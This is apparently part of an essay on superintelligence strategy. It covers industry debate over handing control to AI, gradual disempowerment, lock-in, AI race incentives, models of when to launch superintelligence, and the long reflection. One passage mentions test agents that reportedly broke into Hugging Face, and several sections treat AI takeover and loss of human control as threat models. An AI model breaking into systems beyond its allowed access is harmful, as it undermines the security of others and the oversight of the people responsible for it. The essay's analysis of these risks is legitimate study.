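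*Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Wang compared the moment to December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began solving the hardest problems in an American school mathematics competition. Over the next two years, AI became much better at programming, cyberattacks and working independently. Wang expects AI research to be next, because he thinks it is far less demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis.

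In the essay, Wang found it hard to imagine people controlling AI that improves itself without limits, or AI a thousand times more capable than they are. He accused the industry of "lazy" thinking for assuming that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. He believed AI could give everyone more control over their own lives, but thought the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path". The next day, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he added that "this path is not inevitable". He also praised Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than make AI improve itself.

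Wang did not say what limits he wanted or, as Free Press Journal noted, whether Meta was on the default path. But his argument implies that if nobody could control a system a thousand times more capable than people, it would hardly matter whether a company, a government or the public owned it. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman drew a similar conclusion in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", but insisted that companies must keep building smarter AI.

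These statements were partly aimed at Anthropic. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought people should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars. They say that if AI proves to drive more safely than people, people should drive much less, and that the same may apply to other decisions.

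Amodei rejected the idea that AI should govern. In a reply covered in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He thought AI should often do tasks such as driving a car, designing a drug or writing software by itself, but he distinguished these from governing the world. He said people might want to limit AI even in such tasks, for example if it replaced workers too quickly.

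The distinction is clear when AI does one task, but less clear when it does thousands that depend on one another. If AI systems run the power grid, advise the generals and draft the national budget, ministers may keep the legal right to overrule them but lack the knowledge to do so sensibly. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) doubts that any company has a stable plan for keeping people in charge. He considers every alternative to a handover worse, except not building superintelligence, because a society that kept people in charge would be under constant pressure to hand control to AI.

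### Can competition undo the choice?

Bostrom described that pressure in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which imagines a future where minds run as software and can copy themselves. Some minds only work, while others also spend time on friendship, jokes, music and love. If these activities don't help a mind earn more, the minds that give them up will make more copies and eventually outnumber the rest. Minds might also hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient programs, until nobody was left who could experience anything. Each step would make sense to whoever took it, even if nobody wanted the result.

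A small disadvantage is enough if it lasts. Suppose people who protect human values begin with 99 per cent of the world's wealth, but their wealth grows slightly more slowly than everyone else's. If *s* is their share and *δ* is the difference in growth rates, the ratio of their wealth to that of their competitors after *t* years is

*s*/(1 − *s*) = 99e⁻ᵟᵗ

The table shows how long they would remain dominant.

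| Difference in yearly growth | Years until they own half | Years until they own 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| 1 percentage point | 460 | 920 |
| 10 percentage points | 46 | 92 |

If the difference were 1 point, good policy could therefore still influence what happens for several centuries. But AI could make the economy grow much faster, which could also make the differences between groups much larger. The people in the table might still get richer the whole time, since 1 per cent of an enormous economy can be more than 99 per cent of a small one. A small share is dangerous mainly if those who own the rest can take it away.

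In *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption*, AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gave one reason for optimism, which is that people with good values can often copy the strategy of ruthless competitors. They can invest nearly everything now and spend it on a good life later, so their wealth need not grow more slowly than their competitors'. But people who care about living well today cannot postpone it forever, and they cannot copy a strategy that their values forbid, such as threatening to kill millions of people.

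In a 2025 talk titled *Can Goodness Compete?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI, asked whether good values can survive this kind of competition over the long term. The question remains even if engineers learn to make AI do exactly what its owners want. Obedient AI would help every owner compete, including the most ruthless, and the others might have to sacrifice more and more to keep up.

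*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control this way without any AI rebelling. Governments, companies and culture now serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work and fight the wars, those who run these institutions have less reason to care what most people want. Countries whose governments live on oil money give some idea of the danger, because rulers who do not need taxes can more easily ignore their citizens.

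Kulveit and colleagues also think the usual remedies may fail together. Voters might ask the state to restrain companies, but the richest companies could influence the state and pay for most of what voters read and watch. People would still have votes and property, but might become less and less able to use them. This is a serious objection to relying on a public dividend, since its recipients would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

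None of these arguments shows that the loss is unavoidable. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence AI has in important institutions and limiting it before people become dependent. In the table's example, a tax that transferred the competitors' extra growth to the slower group would keep the shares constant forever, but somebody must be able to collect it from everyone. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could reliably control this kind of evolution, and that it would have to do so before the fastest-growing competitors became too strong.

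### How AI could stop the competition

The opposite danger to endless competition is *lock-in*, where some feature of society becomes very hard to change for a very long time. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that decisions made this century could have permanent effects. In the past, even the strongest rulers died, their successors disagreed with them, and new technologies gave their rivals an advantage. Advanced AI could remove all three causes of change. An institution run by AI would never have to age, its leaders could design successors who share their aims, and there may eventually be no important technologies left for a rival to discover.

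In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) describe how an institution could use AI to preserve its goals. It could store a detailed description of them and use AI systems to interpret them in new situations. It could also keep many copies of the description and the AI systems, compare them regularly and replace any that had changed. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers supported such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, they think it could pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

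Such lengths of time are less absurd than they sound, because an institution can keep several copies of a rule. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and the institution restores whatever the majority of copies contain. With three copies, the chance that at least two go wrong in the same year is about 3 in a million. With nine copies, the chance that at least five do is about 1 in 8 trillion. These odds hold only if errors are independent, and a single hacker or bad software update might corrupt every copy at once.

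Finnveden and colleagues were describing what is technically possible, and they had to assume that people can build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it. If people can't, they might still lock in goals, but nobody would have chosen them. The institution must also be stronger than any outside competitor. On a single planet, a world government or a firm agreement between the strongest states could meet this condition. Among groups spread across many stars, meeting it might depend on whether defenders could hold their territory against attackers.

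Lock-in could protect good institutions or bad ones. Guardians whom nobody could bribe or frighten could uphold a constitution that guarantees elections and individual rights. A dictator could use the same methods to make a tyranny permanent, with soldiers who never disobeyed and no successor to bring reform. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill warns against locking in values too early, because every past generation has held moral views that later ones found appalling. It would be safer to lock in very little, perhaps only a ban on seizing total power and a way for people to keep changing their minds. Even that would need enough force behind it to stop anyone who broke the agreement.

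### When an early choice lasts

Competition is more likely to undo a choice if many independent groups are competing, if the choice makes its supporters much poorer or weaker, and if attack is easier than defence. Full automation could create these conditions. A country that kept people in every factory might fall behind so quickly that it had to abandon the policy within decades. Rules about tool AI are therefore likely to be temporary unless they cover all the main competitors or machines are only slightly cheaper than people.

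An early choice is more likely to last if the alternatives perform about equally well, or if its supporters are strong enough to protect it. Who owns AI may be easier to decide for the long term than whether AI replaces workers, because public ownership does not necessarily make a company less productive. A country could give every citizen an equal stake in its AI companies and still compete, if it left those companies enough money to grow. It would then have to keep citizens' rights secure after the state stopped needing their work, a problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe. AI that enforced those rights could help, if people could trust it.

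The best time to make some of these choices may be before superintelligence exists. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that superintelligence with the right goals could solve many of the problems that rapid progress creates, but that some will come too early for it to help. The paper argues that people need to prepare some solutions in advance, such as agreements to share power.

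Suppose two countries are competing for the world's future resources, and the loser would get nothing. Each thinks half of the resources would be worth 90 per cent as much to it as all of them, because half is more than it could easily use. Each should then prefer an equal division as long as it believes its own chance of winning is below 90 per cent. This gives both countries a selfish reason to sign an agreement to share the resources while the result is in doubt, but not once one of them is almost certain to win.

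## Does "it will happen anyway" justify speeding it up?

Barnett and colleagues think the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. They have chosen to hasten it, arguing that someone else would do the work anyway and that sooner is better because full automation could lengthen billions of lives, end chronic pain and let people shape their own moods. Inevitability alone is no reason to speed anything up, because if others are certain to build something harmful, helping them only brings the harm forward.

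The two claims also conflict. About 170,000 people die every day, so if AI could prevent nearly all of those deaths, having it a month earlier would save about five million lives. Anyone who joins an AI company for that reason must believe their work makes AI arrive sooner, so they can't excuse the risks by saying their work makes no difference.

### What one developer changes

A worker is replaceable if someone else would do the same job with the same results. When an engineer turns down an ordinary job, the company hires the next candidate and loses only the difference in skill between the two. The best AI researchers are much harder to replace, which is why companies will pay so much for them. According to Drago, one refused a billion-dollar offer from Meta, which reportedly had to add another $500 million to persuade him.

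In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who needs work and is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams used the case to argue that a person's own commitments matter as well as the results. But even if only results matter, George's reason for taking the job is that he would do the research more slowly, so he has no reason to work harder than the other man would.

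Some AI companies defend their work in a similar way, saying that careful developers should not leave the frontier to careless ones. Suppose the first superintelligence would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster if a careful company stayed out of the race. If the company joins, it has a 25 per cent chance of winning, and its system would have only a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Joining therefore lowers the overall risk to 17.5 per cent. However, an extra competitor can make everyone hurry, as Armstrong and colleagues found in their model of an AI race. If the company's entry raises the risk by more than 2.5 percentage points whoever wins, joining makes a disaster more likely.

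Developers also affect who controls the technology. Two companies could build equally capable systems in the same month, one intending to share power and the other to keep it, and the effects of such early choices may last for a very long time. So even if superintelligence is certain to arrive, a developer can still change when it arrives, how safe it is and who benefits from it.

### Why recruit for the inevitable?

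Barnett and colleagues end their essay with a job advertisement, which Drago takes as a sign that they don't really believe their cause is inevitable. People who did, he argues, would not need to do anything for it. He compares Barnett and colleagues to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to start one, and to John Calvin, who taught that God had already chosen whom to save but never stopped preaching.

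This fails as a refutation. Ancient philosophers discussed a similar mistake, the lazy argument: if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to recover *by* calling a doctor. Calvin could likewise say that God saves people through preaching. Barnett and colleagues can say that full automation will come whatever any one engineer does, but will come sooner if more engineers help.

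That answer weakens their position in another way. If the technology will arrive because thousands of people choose to build it, enough refusals would at least delay it. Those who bring the date forward are also partly responsible for any harm that happens because the technology came early. Drago's argument shows that the people Barnett and colleagues most want to hire have some influence over when AI arrives, though it does not show that anyone can stop it.

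### The price of a year

Whether sooner is better depends on how much safety a delay would buy. In the simplest case, superintelligence either kills everyone or saves everyone then alive from dying, and only people alive today count. About 62 million people die each year out of about 8.2 billion, or 0.76 per cent. Let *m* be that share, *p* the chance of universal death if developers launch now, and *q* the chance if they wait a year. Waiting saves more lives on average when

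(1 − *m*)(1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*

which is the same as

*p* − *q* > *m*(1 − *q*)

If the remaining risk is small, a year's delay saves as many lives as it loses, on average, when it cuts the chance of everyone dying by about 0.76 percentage points. If the risk after waiting is still 50 per cent, a cut of 0.38 points is enough, because half of the people who died during the year would probably have died in the disaster anyway. By this calculation, a year of research that cut the risk from 10 to 9 per cent would be worth the wait, but a cut to only 9.5 per cent would not.

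The answer depends on a person's age and health. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying within a year, so for them even a tiny gain in safety would justify waiting a year. An 85-year-old's chance is roughly 8 per cent. Old and sick people therefore have the most to gain from an early launch, if it goes well.

This simple calculation ignores how long and how good the extra lives would be, so it understates the harm of delay if successful AI would give people centuries of health. It also ignores other catastrophes that might happen during the wait. Other omissions make it overstate the harm of delay. New treatments take time to reach people, and if they saved only half of those who would have died that year, the break-even point would fall to about 0.38 points. Barnett himself has estimated a one in three chance that wages will fall below what people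 need to live on within 20 years, and Drago asks how people would then pay for life extension. AI could also leave everyone alive but powerless, which the calculation counts as a complete success.

### Bostrom's operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the length and quality of life. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient might die during surgery, but without it the disease will kill him.

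Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Launching immediately then gives people more expected life than never launching, as long as the chance of universal death is below

1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. These limits are so high because the alternative considered is never launching, but most supporters of a halt want to launch later, when it is safer.

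Bostrom therefore also works out how long people should wait if safety research reduces the danger by a fixed share each year. Let *p* now be the danger at the start and *r* the rate at which it falls, and let *m* and *k* be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m* + *r*)/(*m* − *k*)]

or zero if this is negative. The table gives some of the results listed in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

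| Yearly fall in danger | 5% danger at start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Launching at once is usually better when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little. A short wait is better when progress is very fast, because the danger soon becomes small. Waiting a decade or more is justified only if the danger starts high and progress is fairly slow.

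The best time to launch depends heavily on the assumptions. If the danger starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best wait in Bostrom's basic model is zero. It rises to 29 years if people value each future year of life 3 per cent less than the year before, but returns to zero if life after a successful launch would also be twice as good. Adding some aversion to risk then raises it to about four years.

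One of Bostrom's assumptions makes the best wait much shorter. He gives everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, so that people live 40 more years on average. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual number. For a 20 per cent danger that falls by a tenth each year, replacing this rate with the actual 0.76 per cent lengthens the best wait in his formula from 8 months to about 11 years. The true answer would be a little under 11 years, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages.

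### Hurry, then stop

Bostrom thinks safety research would progress fastest in the first weeks or months after researchers built a system capable enough to launch, because they could test it directly and use it to help with their work. Progress would then slow as they ran out of easier problems. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

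Developers can follow this advice only if they are able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead for extra precautions, but he notes that any lead is now only a few months. A company that speeds up development also encourages its rivals to speed up, and may be left with no time for those precautions. Systems can also be dangerous before deployment, since OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

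But pauses can also go wrong. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early and people decide it was pointless, they may refuse a later one that would have done more good. A pause with an exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories. A pause might also never end. If the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, they will postpone the launch each time the date arrives.

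For these reasons, Bostrom says that his analysis does not imply any particular policy. Some readers took it as a stronger recommendation. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his summary in *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, also reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

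The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient chooses the risk for himself, and if he dies, his family lives on. An AI company would be risking the lives of eight billion people, without having asked most of them, and would be paid for it. Even if an early launch were the best gamble for the average person, that would not give a company the right to take it on everyone's behalf.

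### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* counts only people now alive. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that this view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. Counting future people as well changes the answer enormously.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concludes that utilitarians should maximise safety rather than speed. Each year of delay prevents some of the vast number of happy lives that an advanced civilisation could support in space, but delay loses only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of its value. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would make up for that. To make up for a one-year delay, the risk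 would need to fall by one ten-millionth of a percentage point, compared with 0.76 points if only people now alive count.

The two papers are consistent, because in 2003 Bostrom already accepted that speed matters more to someone who cares only about existing people. Someone can also justify much more patience than his 2026 model supports without believing in a billion-year future. If all future generations together matter only as much as the people alive today, universal death is twice as bad and the break-even point halves to 0.38 points. If they matter ten times as much, it falls to about 0.07.

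Even on this view, humanity should not wait forever, because something else may destroy it in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of launching against this background risk. Humanity should wait as long as each extra year raises its chance of surviving the launch by a larger proportion than the yearly background risk. If the danger again starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year (Trammell and Aschenbrenner's rough figure), the best time to launch is after about 29 years, when the danger has fallen below 1 per cent.

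With the same starting danger and the same progress in safety, the best wait is 8 months in Bostrom's model, about a decade with realistic death rates, and nearly three decades if the aim is for humanity to survive. With slower progress or a higher background risk, people would have to accept more danger at launch, and Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. Selfish developers would accept even more risk, so they might respond to better safety methods by launching earlier, which would cancel much of the improvement in safety.

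The case for speeding up is strongest for someone who counts only people now alive and thinks AI is already fairly safe or that waiting would hardly make it safer. Barnett, who holds something close to this view, has written that AI is unlikely to take power by force and that a pause would not reduce that risk much. These are claims about AI safety, and the history of simultaneous inventions is not evidence for them. A person could accept that full automation will come eventually and still have good reason to want it delayed by decades.

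### A pause to decide what to want

If long delays sacrifice so little of the future, humanity could take time to decide what kind of future it wants. Ord proposes three phases in *The Precipice* (2020), which *What is existential security* quotes. First, people should reach "existential security", where the risk of a permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. Next, in the *long reflection*, they should work out what is truly valuable before doing anything irreversible. Only then should they try to achieve humanity's full potential.

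MacAskill is the best-known advocate of the long reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which he imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years, or perhaps a million, debating what matters. His reason, which is also his reason for not locking in values too early, is that people today are probably making moral mistakes as large as that of Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. Ten thousand years is 0.001 per cent of a billion-year future.

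MacAskill would let AI systems offer moral arguments but leave the judgements to people, at least at first. He thinks it would be reckless to tell a superintelligence to find out what is right and then do it. He also assumes that by the time of the long reflection, people would have far more advanced technology and vastly greater intelligence than today. Much of the transformation would already have happened, so the long reflection is not a way to stay modern.

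Lukas Gloor, whose criticism MichaelA also quotes, doubts that a plan like this protects against the worst futures. If careful and well-meaning people controlled the world for thousands of years, they would probably avoid those futures anyway. The greater danger is passing a point of no return before such people are in control, so planning to think carefully later doesn't remove the need to prevent that now.

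Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that the authority needed to hold the pause would itself be dangerous. Most irreversible changes come from millions of people making similar small choices about where to live, what to buy and what to believe, rather than from one dramatic decision. Within a few decades, the result is too hard to undo. To prevent this for centuries, an authority would have to control far more of daily life than it would to prevent nuclear war. Hanson thinks such a body would deserve the name "world government".

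He also thinks the pause might never end. People who grew up in a static society devoted to debate would come to see it as normal, and many as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. The long reflection would then lock in one kind of society, the outcome its supporters want to avoid.

Ord tried to avoid this problem. He rejects a world run as one big country because it might become totalitarian or make bad values permanent. He prefers the fewest binding rules that would stop one or two countries from ruining humanity's future. Hanson could accept that such rules might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, but they would not stop the gradual changes he describes. If the rules covered only a few exceptional acts, such as redesigning human biology, society would keep changing in other ways throughout the reflection, and some of those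 changes would be permanent.

*Robin Hanson on the long reflection*, a forum discussion, attributes the dispute to values, since Hanson does not particularly want the distant future to be good by today's standards. This may explain why he sees little benefit in a long reflection, but it does not answer his worry about power. Someone who cares deeply about present values should fear a permanent authority that might get them wrong even more than he does. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress could make people worse at reasoning, and therefore at moral progress.

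Hanson's objection is strong against a freeze on all irreversible change, but much weaker against a limited delay. He allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time while they consider especially important decisions. A ban on superintelligence for a few decades is closer to that than to 10,000 years of philosophy. Its founders could make it less likely to become permanent by having it expire unless a large majority of members voted to renew it. A small group then couldn't keep the ban in place forever, though it might be able to end the ban while it was still needed.
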